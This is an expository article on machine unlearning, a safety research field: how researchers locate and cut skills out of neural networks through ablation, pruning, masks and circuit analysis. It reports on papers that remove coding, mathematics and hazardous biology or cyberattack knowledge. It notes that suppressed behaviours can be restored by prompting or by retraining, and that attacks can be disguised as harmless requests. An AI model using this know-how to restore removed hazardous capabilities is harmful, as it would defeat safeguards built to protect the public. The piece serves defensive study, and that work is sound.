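# Finding and removing whole skills from trained neural networks

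## What it means to cut a skill out of a network

Capability removal is the attempt to delete one ability from a trained neural network while leaving its other abilities intact. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts gradually until the program does well on its training data. A trained language model can do arithmetic, write Python, rhyme and swear, but nobody assigned particular weights to these abilities, and there is no record of which weights serve which ability. Anyone who wants to remove only the Python must first find the parts responsible for it, if such parts exist.

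Removing a skill from a network goes by several names. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, call it machine unlearning. That term usually means undoing the influence of particular training examples, such as one person's private records, but they use it to mean removing the ability that a whole dataset exemplifies.

### Why anyone would want to

One motive for removing skills is safety. Some abilities are dangerous if misused, and a developer who gives millions of people access to a model, or publishes its weights, has little control over who uses it. Pochinkov and Schoots argue that deleting high-risk skills would guard against such misuse, and also against misalignment, where a model's goals differ from its user's. They point out that ordinary safety training can suppress a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it. Users keep finding prompts that bring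 suppressed behaviours back, but no prompt can elicit a skill the model no longer has. In their experiments, they removed coding, a powerful skill with plenty of data and little risk in a laboratory, as a stand-in for skills such as manipulation.

Other developers have a model that occasionally produces abusive text, and they want to remove whatever produces it. Some researchers damage a skill only to find out where in the model it is located. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this with mathematics in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*.

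What counts as success depends on why the skill is being removed. A scientist can learn something about how the network is organised just from a large drop in its score on one task. A developer about to publish the weights needs the skill to stay gone even when outsiders with time and computing power try to restore it.

### The parts of a network

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector's current value and adds the result to it, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. When they say that part of the network "writes to"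 the stream, they mean that it adds a vector to it, as the glossary in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) explains. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

This additive structure makes it convenient to remove a part. Taking away its output removes one term from a sum and leaves the other terms in place, although later parts then compute from a changed input.

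Two kinds of component add to the running vectors. The first, attention heads, carry information from one position in the text to another. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, gathers information from their vectors according to those weights and adds the result to the current vector. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard example. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, and the right continuation is C. In a small two-layer transformer, an early head copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at C includes information about the B before it. In the next layer, a second head, called an induction head, gives the position of C a high weight because the current token is also B, so the network predicts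 C.

Feed-forward layers (many papers call them MLPs) treat each position separately. They hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, according to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constants, the output of such a layer is

FF(x) = f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + … + f(kₙ·x) vₙ

where x is the running vector and each term is one neuron. A neuron therefore consists of one row of input weights, k, and one column of output weights, v. The product k·x is large when x matches the pattern in the input row. The function f, in the simplest case, turns negative values into zero. What remains is the neuron's activation, and it sets how much of the output column the layer adds to the running vector. Many newer models, Llama 3 among them, give each neuron an extra input row that acts as a gate, but the principle is the same.

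To find out what the input rows match, Geva and colleagues picked 160 neurons at random from a 16-layer model, retrieved the 25 passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in the thirteenth to text ending in a time range, and one in the last to passages about television shows. But a layer's output combines many neurons. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single neuron in it. Barez and colleagues also report that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection, which makes it hard to delete one concept by deleting one neuron.

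Many image classifiers use another design, the convolutional network. Its basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image and gives a high output wherever the patch beneath it matches a pattern. Filters in early layers detect edges, and those in deeper layers respond to more complex patterns.

A "unit" is any part that a researcher might remove: a single weight, a neuron, a filter, an attention head, or a connection between parts. The choice of unit greatly changes the size of the search. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which is used in many of these experiments, has 1,024 attention heads, about 459,000 feed-forward neurons and about eight billion weights.

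### Ablation, pruning and masks

Ablation means replacing a unit's output with zero, or with another fixed value such as its average, and running the network again to see which abilities it has lost. Zero works well for feed-forward neurons because their activations already cluster around zero, as Pochinkov and Schoots observed. Some units have activations that cluster around another value, and zeroing those can disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the task, which is an argument for using the average.

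*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for locating and altering parts of a network, describes pruning as permanent ablation. An ablated unit works again once the experimenter switches off the intervention, but pruning changes the weights themselves. Pochinkov and Schoots prune a neuron by setting its input row, its output column and the associated constants to zero.

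A mask assigns a one to each unit kept and a zero to each unit removed. The following example and its numbers are invented. A tiny network has four units, A to D, and two skills, addition and spelling.

| Units removed | Mask (A B C D) | Addition score | Spelling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 1 1 1 | 90% | 88% |
| A | 0 1 1 1 | 90% | 88% |
| B | 1 0 1 1 | 35% | 30% |
| C | 1 1 0 1 | 41% | 87% |
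| All except C | 0 0 1 0 | 2% | 1% |

Removing C roughly halves the addition score and doesn't affect spelling, so C is the one to cut if the goal is to remove addition. Removing B hurts addition even more, but it also severely damages spelling, so B presumably does something that both skills rely on.

Four units have only sixteen possible masks, so one could try them all in an afternoon. But the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B have about 10³⁰⁸, so most of the work in this field goes into guessing which units matter without testing every combination.

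### Skills and facts

A skill, or capability, is something a network can do across many inputs, including inputs that never occurred in training. Adding two long numbers is a skill, because no model could have memorised every sum. A fact is a single stored association, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, an example Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate how researchers trace an association to particular layers and positions. Bair and colleagues similarly define a capability as behaviour that does not rest solely on factual knowledge or memorisation and that requires coordinated computation across several parts of the network.

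Skills and facts are sometimes hard to separate. A model may well recall that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to compute 347 × 28, and most people would call both arithmetic. Useful skills also depend on facts. A model that had lost the names of Python's functions would write poor Python even if its logic were sound.

Researchers can specify a single fact with a few differently worded questions. A skill has no such short description, so they define it by a dataset of problems that exercise it, and the definition misses any part of the skill that the dataset doesn't cover.

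### Responding, being necessary, being sufficient

A claim to have found "the arithmetic neurons" could mean any of three things. The neurons may have high or distinctive activations on arithmetic problems. They may be necessary, meaning that arithmetic gets worse without them. Or they may be sufficient, meaning that they can do arithmetic with the other units switched off. None of these implies the next, and they are easy to confuse.

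Barez and colleagues define necessity and sufficiency numerically. The necessity of a set of units is one minus the ratio of the score after ablating them to the original score. Their sufficiency is the score after ablating everything else, divided by the original score. In the invented network, unit C has a necessity for addition of 1 − 41/90, or 0.54, and a sufficiency of 2/90, or 0.02. Addition suffers badly without C, but C can do almost no addition by itself. Barez and colleagues also measure specificity, which is the damage to the target task as a share of the summed damage to the target and a set of control tasks. With spelling as the only control, C scores 49/(49 + 1), or 0.98, while B scores 55/(55 + 58), or 0.49. For removal, necessity and specificity matter most, and sufficiency is useful but not required.

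Suppose unit A has the highest activation of the four on addition problems. An experimenter who ranked units by activation would cut A first, with no effect on performance. Zhang and colleagues give one reason this happens in real networks: a later layer may cancel what the active unit added. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports a related gap between the information an observer can read out of a network and the information the network uses. The experimenters took the running vector at an equals sign and identified the coordinates from which a simple classifier could best read out a skill. They then replaced up to 256 of those coordinates with their average values, and accuracy on the skill stayed the same in all 32 cases. A unit's selectivity (how strongly it favours one task) is therefore a separate measure from its importance (how much performance falls without it).

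A component is often necessary for a skill without being sufficient for it. The induction head described earlier cannot continue a repeated sequence unless another head has first marked which token came before which. The same is true of the mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues found. Ablating five of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on a test of school-level word problems by about 41 percentage points, and accuracy on general benchmarks by about one. But when the team kept the task-specific heads and ablated most of the others, the model performed poorly, so the task-specific heads are not enough for mathematics on their own.

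A group of units can sometimes pass both tests on a small job. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", but with the six neurons ablated it is "crucial". The team sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured how far each intervention shifted the model's predictions, using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. The team then kept the six, along with four general-purpose neurons that rank among the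 most influential on more than 20% of the prompts in its whole collection, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in those layers. This gave a median divergence of only 0.053.

Few results of this kind are cleaner, but this one still needs two qualifications. The six neurons are sufficient only within their own six layers, since every attention head and all the other layers kept running. They also act redundantly, so removing any one of them does almost no damage, while removing several does. An experimenter who ablated neurons one at a time would have found none of the six necessary and might have concluded that the behaviour had no specific location. Results for larger behaviours tend to be less clean. According to Barez and colleagues, a set of parts is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour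 it is meant to explain.

### The steps of the job

To remove a skill, a researcher first defines it by choosing a forget set of data that represents the skill and a retain set that represents everything worth keeping. The researcher then judges whether the network separates the two well enough for a cut to be possible, picks a type of unit, and scores each unit by how much it matters to the skill and to the rest. The cut is quick because it only involves setting some weights to zero. Testing takes longer, because a low score on the forget set may mean that the skill is gone or only that the usual inputs no longer trigger it.

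## Defining the skill and what must survive

Pochinkov and Schoots used three pairs of forget and retain sets.

| Forget set | Retain set | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|
| Code in many languages, from the code-sharing site GitHub | The Pile, a large collection of general text | Does programming separate from other writing? |
| Python code only | Code in many languages | Does Python separate from programming in general? |
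| Photographs of birds | The other photographs in ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes | Does recognising birds separate from recognising other things? |

About a tenth of the Pile is code, so Pochinkov and Schoots filtered out text labelled as GitHub. OPT-1.3B, a language model from Meta, correctly predicts about 70% of the tokens in the code dataset. If a tenth of the retain set were code and the model lost all its coding ability, the retain score would fall by seven points (0.1 × 70) even if nothing else were damaged. Code from sources other than GitHub stayed in, and Pochinkov and Schoots expect a more thorough filter would have made coding look slightly more separable.

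The Python pair is nested, since Python files are part of the larger code collection and the paper mentions no filter for them. Even a perfect cut would therefore lower the retain score a little. Python also shares loops, variables and functions with most other languages, so a cut that preserves general coding ability can remove at most what the network uses for Python alone, perhaps its syntax and the names of its libraries. Pochinkov and Schoots chose this pair to test whether their method could handle two similar datasets. They found Python harder to separate from code than code from general text, while bird recognition was easy to separate.

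All these sets exist because somebody had already sorted the examples. For toxic language, Pochinkov and Schoots used a collection of online comments with toxicity scores. They treated comments scoring 0.8 or more as toxic and those scoring 0.2 or less as civil, leaving out the ambiguous ones in between. They say their method works only on a capability that is "neatly captured by a dataset". Manipulation, one of the skills they would like to remove, has no ready source of examples like GitHub for code, and people disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation starts. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, expect developers to redefine the target several times as they discover new forms of a harmful capability.

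### Scoring a removal

The basic measures are differences between scores before and after the cut:

forget drop = forget score before − forget score after

retain drop = retain score before − retain score after

gap = forget drop − retain drop

The retain drop is the performance lost on what the model should still be able to do. Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of the neurons at a time, measured both drops after each of 50 steps, and reported the largest gap between them. A single number makes methods easy to compare, but it doesn't show how much general performance was lost. In the largest OPT model they tested, a 35% drop on code came with a 5% drop on general text, and an 80% drop on code came with a 20% drop. The second gap is twice as large (60 against 30), but a developer who still has to sell the model may prefer the first result. Plotting the drop on the skill against the retain drop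 shows the whole trade-off, and a steeper curve means the skill is more separable.

The score can be accuracy or perplexity. For a language model, accuracy is usually the share of tokens for which its top prediction is correct. Perplexity also reflects how confident the model was. It is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity registers damage that leaves the top prediction unchanged, but it has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can inflate it.

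Easy tokens count for a lot in both measures. The 50 most common tokens in the Python data include spaces, line breaks, brackets, "import" and "self", and a model could predict many of these without being able to program. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore repeated the scoring without these 50 tokens, and the removal looked slightly more selective.

On a multiple-choice test, a drop means little until one knows what guessing would score. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, a single-author preprint, edited the weights of several small models to remove hazardous knowledge. On a test of cyberattack knowledge, the score of one of them, Granite-4.2-3B, fell from 38.4% to 31.5%. That looks like a loss of 18%. But the questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing would still get about 25%. The useful quantity is

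share lost = (before − after) / (before − chance)

which here is 6.9/13.4, or 51%. In Gemma-3-4B the same method lowered the score from 41.1% to 39.1%, and the share lost was only 12%. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, accordingly take random guessing as the target for multiple-choice questions on the forget set. A score far below chance would be a bad sign, since a model needs some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them so reliably.

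Experimenters also need to compare their results with those from removing the same number of units at random. If cutting 400 chosen neurons lowers a coding score by 30 points and cutting 400 random ones lowers it by 28, the careful selection accounts for only two points. The gap between the drops in code and general-text accuracy needs the same comparison. OPT-1.3B starts at about 70% on code and 51% on general text, so damage that made it get everything wrong would produce a gap of about 19 points with no selectivity. Pochinkov and Schoots ran random removals for this reason. When they reversed the task, forgetting general text and keeping code, the best random result changed, and some of their methods for choosing attention neurons did worse than random.

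Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) also used the random baseline to measure collateral damage in *Math Neurosurgery*. Removing the weights they had linked to mathematics lowered scores on other tasks about as much as removing the same number of random weights. The remaining collateral damage therefore seems to depend on how many weights they removed, not on which ones. But their mathematics scores come from 200 test questions, and a score near 50% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about seven points either way. That is precise enough to show that a skill has collapsed, but not to distinguish two good methods. Pochinkov and Schoots could count every token as a question, and they used samples of 100,000 tokens.

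### Choosing a demanding retain set

Almost any removal will seem harmless to the model's other knowledge if the retain set contains only unrelated material. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how close each retain example was to the forget set in the model's internal vectors, and found that performance dropped most on the closest examples. A developer who removes knowledge of nerve agents and then tests the model on film trivia will miss the damage to its knowledge of ordinary chemistry.

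Hu and colleagues argue that the standard benchmarks have this flaw, and they built harder tests by mixing the two sets. One query asks what Harry Potter sees in a magic mirror, which the model should have forgotten, and then asks about a kingdom in a different series of novels, which it should still know. They scored how much of the original model's answer to the second question survived. After gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forget text less likely, the score was 0.31 when they asked the second question alone and 0.14 when they asked both together. Other methods did similarly badly. However, Hu and colleagues don't give this score for the original model on the paired questions, so it is hard to say how much of the drop, if any, comes from asking two things at once.

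*PreUnlearn* (2026) also warns that standard evaluations can miss collateral damage, and proposes comparing a forget set with the evaluation sets before removing anything. That seems sensible, because a dataset is easy to change, while damage discovered after release can be difficult to deal with.

### When the data miss the skill

A forget set can capture the format of a task instead of the skill it requires. GitHub files have a distinctive layout, and Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether their pruned models lost an understanding of programming or only the ability to handle text in that format. Multiple-choice tests carry a similar risk, because a network may have attention heads that process the format regardless of subject. One remedy is to include harmless material in the same format in the retain set, and to test the forgotten skill in a format that the forget set did not use. A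 model that can no longer complete Python files but can still explain in English what a sorting algorithm does has lost less of the skill than its forget score indicates.

Vocabulary can mislead in the same way. Hu and colleagues took general-knowledge questions and replaced one wrong answer with a term common in the forget set. In an abstract algebra question, for example, one wrong answer became "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme. The questions could still be answered without any knowledge of biology, but accuracy fell from about 61% to 50% for a model that had undergone RMU, a method that scrambles the internal vectors for hazardous text. The model had apparently learned to fail when certain words appeared. Models treated with the other methods they tested remained accurate.

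In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a network to learn virology in a part that they could later delete, using 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to mark the relevant text. After they deleted that part and briefly retrained the network, its loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on text about hazardous biology was 0.182 higher than before the deletion. It was still 0.171 higher when they left the 20 marker words out of the calculation, so the damage went well beyond those words.

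Many skills also contain other skills. A school word problem about apples and prices requires arithmetic, but the model must first read it. A cut that destroyed either skill would lower the mathematics score. Christ and colleagues therefore measured mathematics with GSM8K, a set of such problems, and used RACE, a reading comprehension test, and MMLU, a general knowledge test, to represent what should survive. If the GSM8K score collapses and the RACE score holds, the model can presumably still read.

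This is a good design, but it has two weaknesses. MMLU includes some mathematics, as Christ and colleagues acknowledge, so a clean removal should lower its score slightly. The tests also differ in format: on GSM8K the model is given eight worked examples and writes out its reasoning, while on RACE and MMLU it chooses among options. A cut that left arithmetic intact but ruined the ability to write several connected steps would therefore produce the same pattern of scores. Adding a retain task that needs step-by-step writing but no mathematics would help to rule this out.

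### One skill with harmful and harmless uses

Some forget sets capture the skill well, but people need that skill. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that has forgotten biological weapons and is asked about treating migraines with Botox. Botulinum toxin is both a medicine and a potential weapon, so the question doesn't clearly belong in either set. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of what a weapon-maker would need to know. A narrow forget set leaves that knowledge in place, and one broad enough to cover it would make the model useless for biology. They call such capabilities entangled and accept that removing one may necessarily harm the other. They claim only that their method might reduce that harm.

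Barez and colleagues argue that the difficulty arises because a capability, unlike a single fact, draws on many pieces of knowledge. A model that has lost its examples of software attacks might rebuild the ability from basic programming concepts that are each harmless. They also warn that a model that no longer understands security flaws may be unable to recognise and avoid them in its own work, and this harm may not show up in retain scores. These are arguments, not experimental results, but they are a problem for anyone who hopes to define a dangerous skill by its subject. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) also questions whether developers can successfully target a topic such as synthetic biology for removal.

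In an appendix, Cloud and colleagues suggest targeting a disposition instead, meaning what a network tends to do with its capabilities. A security researcher and a criminal hacker have largely the same skills, so there may be no separate hacking skill to delete. But they use those skills differently, and Cloud and colleagues speculate that the disposition to hack harmfully could be localized even where the capability could not. Their closest evidence is a toy experiment in which an agent learned to walk to two kinds of square on a small grid. When they switched off the module responsible for seeking the unwanted kind, the agent could still walk normally but headed for the other kind.

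Removing a disposition could help against misalignment, where the worry is what the model will do on its own. It protects much less against misuse, because the model keeps the capability, and anyone who can restore the disposition can use it. Cloud and colleagues warn that further training after the removal could change an agent's disposition, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further.

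A forget set for a disposition has to hold the skill constant and vary its use. Ronchetti comes close to this with matched pairs of requests, such as exploiting a software flaw and checking that a patch has fixed it. He argues that the harmless half of each pair should serve as the retain set, instead of general web text. With one of his methods, Qwen3.5-4B complied with 3.9% of the harmful requests, down from 22.5%, and kept its full accuracy on the harmless ones. Gemma-3-4B's compliance fell much less, from 30.6% to 23.3%. The Qwen result is an impressive change in behaviour, but a model that still does all the defensive work must contain a good deal of knowledge about how the flaws work, so an attacker who disguises an attack as a patch test may get much of what he wants.

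The collateral damage from removing a skill also depends on the network, even when the forget and retain datasets stay the same. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul and Rudner (2026) tested three removal methods on six models whose training had separated the forget and retain subjects inside the network to different degrees. For the same amount of forgetting, the best-separated models had roughly four times less collateral damage under two of the methods and 1.3 times less under the third.

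## How far trained networks divide into separate parts

Wybitul and Rudner trained their models to keep certain subjects apart. Ordinary training only reduces the error in a network's predictions, so one neuron may serve both arithmetic and spelling if that lowers the error. The network may still divide into parts with separate functions, and the degree to which it does is called its modularity. A developer could cut one part out of a highly modular network and leave the others working, but any cut to a network with no modularity would damage several skills, however carefully the developer chose the units.

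The strictest test is double dissociation, which comes from neuroscience. As described in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026), damage to one region impairs function A and spares B, while damage to another region does the reverse. Either result alone is weaker evidence, because the function that survives may be the easier of the two. Many studies of artificial networks use less demanding measures, such as how strongly the units are linked or how many important units two tasks share.

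### Dividing a network by its wiring

Researchers can look for modules without knowing what the network does. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats a network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and each weight is a link. An algorithm called spectral clustering sorts the neurons into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Each group has some share of its link strength going to neurons outside the group, and the score for a division is the sum of these shares. A low score means the groups are well separated.

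Any uneven set of weights will divide into groups somewhat by chance. The experimenters therefore shuffled the weights in each layer 320 times and clustered every shuffled copy too. The trained and pruned networks often divided more cleanly than all 320 copies. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) also reports that trained networks usually divide better than they did before training. But the 2020 paper calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", so training seems to make networks more modular, but still not very modular.

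A well-connected group of neurons may not have a distinct function. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested this in image classifiers in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They grouped neurons either by their weights or by how closely their activations were correlated, then ablated each group and compared the damage with that from ablating 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. More of the groups were highly important than chance would predict. However, the typical group was more important than a random group in VGG-16 but slightly less important in ResNet18.

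Hod and colleagues could usually construct a single image that activated a whole group of neurons more strongly than a random group, which suggests that the neurons in a group detect related features. But ablating a group rarely hurt some classes much more than others, and the groups were often less specific to a class than random ones. They probably correspond to textures and shapes that many classes share. Pochinkov and Schoots found bird recognition easy to remove, so some parts of the network matter mainly for birds, but an algorithm that doesn't use the forget set won't necessarily put those parts together.

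### Learning a mask for each function

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) instead started with a chosen task. They froze a trained network's weights and searched for the ones it needs to perform that task.

Their method gives every weight wᵢ an adjustable number lᵢ. The probability of keeping the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), which starts at 0.9. At each step, the method draws a random mask of ones and zeros, b, from these probabilities and runs the network with the masked weights. It then adjusts the numbers lᵢ, but never the weights, to reduce

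task error with weights (w₁b₁, w₂b₂, …) + α(l₁ + l₂ + …)

The second term pushes every keeping probability down, so a weight tends to survive only if removing it hurts performance on the task. The constant α sets how strong this push is. A choice between zero and one has no slope for training to follow, so the method uses a smooth approximation to find which way to adjust each lᵢ. At the end, it keeps the weights whose probability exceeds one half. Csordás and colleagues insisted on a mask of ones and zeros because values in between could rescale the weights and change the function the mask was supposed to reveal.

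They asked whether a network uses different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses the same weights when one function comes up twice. To test specialisation, they trained small networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the middle, so there was some specialisation. When a simple feed-forward network kept only its addition weights and received a multiplication problem, it tended to add the numbers. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, tended to give invalid answers, suggesting that its two operations were more intertwined.

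In the test of reuse, the networks had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. One adding mechanism would have been enough, but the networks learned two. After the experimenters deleted the weights for the first sum, the feed-forward network got 20% of first sums and 94% of second sums right. The recurrent network got 2% and 100%. Deleting the weights for the second sum had the opposite effect, which makes this a double dissociation between two copies of the same skill.

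This makes a skill harder to remove. If a developer's forget set contained only first sums, removal would delete one copy and the score on those sums would collapse, but the network could still add. Csordás and colleagues found something similar when they trained a mask on easy problems from a mathematics collection. The weights it kept did worse on hard problems than the full network did, even though the same rules govern both. Removal based on a forget set of easy problems may therefore miss some of the weights used for hard ones.

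They suggest that networks duplicate functions because reusing one requires routing its inputs and outputs. To use one adder for both sums, a network would have to bring each pair of numbers to the same place in the same form and then send the result to the right output. It is hard for ordinary layers to move information without changing it. Transformers have attention heads that move information, so they might reuse functions more.

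The experimenters also examined image classifiers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They trained one mask on all the classes and another with one class left out. Under the second mask, accuracy fell considerably on the omitted class but barely changed on the others. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network tended to misclassify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. The mask presumably kept the weights for blue backgrounds because they were needed for other classes.

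### Experts in a trained transformer

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for modules in two language models, Switch Transformer and T5. In Switch Transformer, every second feed-forward layer consists of separate blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to one of them. The version they studied had 16 experts in each of these layers. T5 is an ordinary transformer without experts, so they sorted the neurons of each trained layer into groups, using an earlier method based on correlations among neurons. This grouping doesn't change T5's computation.

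They tested the neurons on 576 small jobs, which they call sub-functions. Of these, 529 involve telling apart two senses of the same word. Another 39 involve judging whether a factual statement is true, with one job for each type of relation. The other eight come from standard language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. Each job has two possible answers, so a neuron's activation can be used as a guess.

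They scored the guesses by average precision. To calculate it, they sorted the examples by the neuron's highest activation anywhere in the text, went down the list, and at each positive example noted what share of the examples so far were positive. The score is the average of these shares. For example, if a list of four runs positive, negative, positive, negative, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. Low activation can also indicate a positive example, so they scored the reversed order as well and took the better result. An uninformative neuron gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

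For each job, they took the top 1% of neurons in each layer. Two jobs of the same kind shared far more top neurons than two jobs of different kinds. In untrained models, the overlap was about 1% for every pairing, as expected by chance. In trained models, facts and tasks still shared many more top neurons than expected by chance, so some neurons ranked highly for both. Removing a task by deleting its top neurons would risk losing some facts as well.

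Zhang and colleagues next tested whether specialised neurons cluster together. They called a group of neurons a functional expert if it contained so many of the top neurons for one kind of job that chance would produce at least that many less than once in a thousand times. They then repeated the count after dividing the same neurons into random groups.

| Kind of job | T5, groups by correlation | T5, random groups | Switch, its own experts | Switch, random groups |
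|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sense | 33.8% | 25.2% | 35.4% | 22.6% |
| Facts | 21.4% | 6.1% | 26.0% | 5.2% |
| Tasks | 12.0% | 0.7% | 21.9% | 0.3% |

The percentages are the share of groups that qualified. Many random groups qualify for word senses because the statistical test treats the 529 jobs as independent, although many of those jobs rely on the same neurons. A group that happens to contain a few of those neurons is credited separately for each job that uses them. The results should therefore be compared with those for random groups, and by that comparison the grouping is weak for word senses and strong for tasks. T5's result is somewhat weaker evidence than Switch Transformer's, since a method that groups correlated neurons will tend to put neurons with similar roles together.

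These scores only show which neurons respond to a job. To test whether the network needs them, the team ranked the experts on four language tasks and added random noise to the activations of the top 10% in T5's last four layers, about 3% of all the experts in the model. Average accuracy fell by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. Once they disturbed more than 6% of the neurons in those layers, disturbing whole experts did more damage than disturbing the same number of top-scoring individual neurons. They concluded that the neurons in an expert work together.

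The experiment has no retain set, so it shows that a small share of the experts is necessary for the tasks, but not that word senses or facts survive without them. These experts also mattered for five tasks that were not used to choose them, so they probably support something that many sentence-level tasks require. That makes them a poor target for removing just one of those tasks.

The effect in Switch Transformer was much weaker. The team barred the router in the last four layers from using the functional experts for a task, then trained the model briefly on that task. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 72.8%, compared with 73.2% for the original model with the same training. Accuracy was higher without the functional experts on two of the tasks. This suggests that a model can do without them fairly easily. It doesn't show that they had been idle, because other experts may have taken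 over during the brief training.

Zhang and colleagues also trained both models from scratch to see when the modules form. They saved each model every 5,000 steps, ranked its experts and neurons by how well they did each job, and compared successive rankings. The ranking of experts became largely stable after about 15% of training, and that of individual neurons after about 75%. Random groups of neurons also settled more slowly than the experts, which suggests that the experts' stability isn't only a result of averaging over many neurons. The role of each region therefore seems to be set early in training, and the details within it later. An attempt to keep a skill separate during training would probably have to begin early.

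### Parts that several tasks share

The case against modularity comes mostly from research on circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's parts, and the connections between them, that can still do a task after the experimenter replaces the activity in the rest of the network.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model reads that two people went somewhere and that one of them gave a present to someone, and it must name the other person. In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one. The experimenters replaced each attention head's output with its output on a different prompt and measured how much the answer changed. Of the 32 heads among the most important for either task, 25 were important for both.

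The names task and the colour task have little in common on the surface, but the network solves them in much the same way. Some attention heads detect a word that occurs twice, and later heads copy the answer from earlier in the text. Deleting the copying heads would probably ruin both skills. Only the names task relies on the few heads that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. These heads are also active on the colour task, but their signal is too noisy to help. Adjusting four heads so that the colour circuit behaved like the names circuit raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%. Parts that contribute nothing to a skill can therefore become useful to it after a small change elsewhere, so the removal of a skill may not last.

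Not every pair of tasks shares heads this way. Other researchers had found a circuit in GPT-2 Small for choosing a year later than a given one, and the paper notes that it shares essentially no heads with the names circuit.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, made a broader comparison, of ten tasks in five models with two to eight billion weights. Five tasks were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five were functional, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. For each task, they found the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections the circuits shared, divided by the number found in at least one of them.

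The circuits showed hardly any sign of a separate language module. If there were one, the formal circuits would overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the functional ones. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits, 0.11 between two functional circuits, and 0.11 between one of each. Two circuits of 100 connections would share about 26 of them at an overlap of 0.15, and about 20 at 0.11. The tasks weren't fully independent either, since their circuits shared more connections than they would by chance. The average circuits ranged from 0.7% to 3% of a model's connections, and two random circuits of that size would share only one to three connections in 100.

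The result changed when Hanna and colleagues tested whether one task's circuit could do another task. Both formal and functional circuits did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type. Two circuits can apparently share few connections and still do similar work, perhaps because the network has several ways to reach the same result. The measured overlap also depends on whether heads or connections are compared, since two tasks may use the same heads but connect them differently.

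Some apparent sharing may come from the answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that a set of heads chosen on symbolic problems also affected problems in ordinary English. But both versions ended in yes or no, so the heads may handle the answer rather than the reasoning. The paper warns against assuming either that heads are reused in a new setting or that they aren't. This caution is consistent with the results of Csordás and colleagues, whose networks shared weights mainly where tasks had the same inputs and outputs, not where they required the same operation.

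### Larger models

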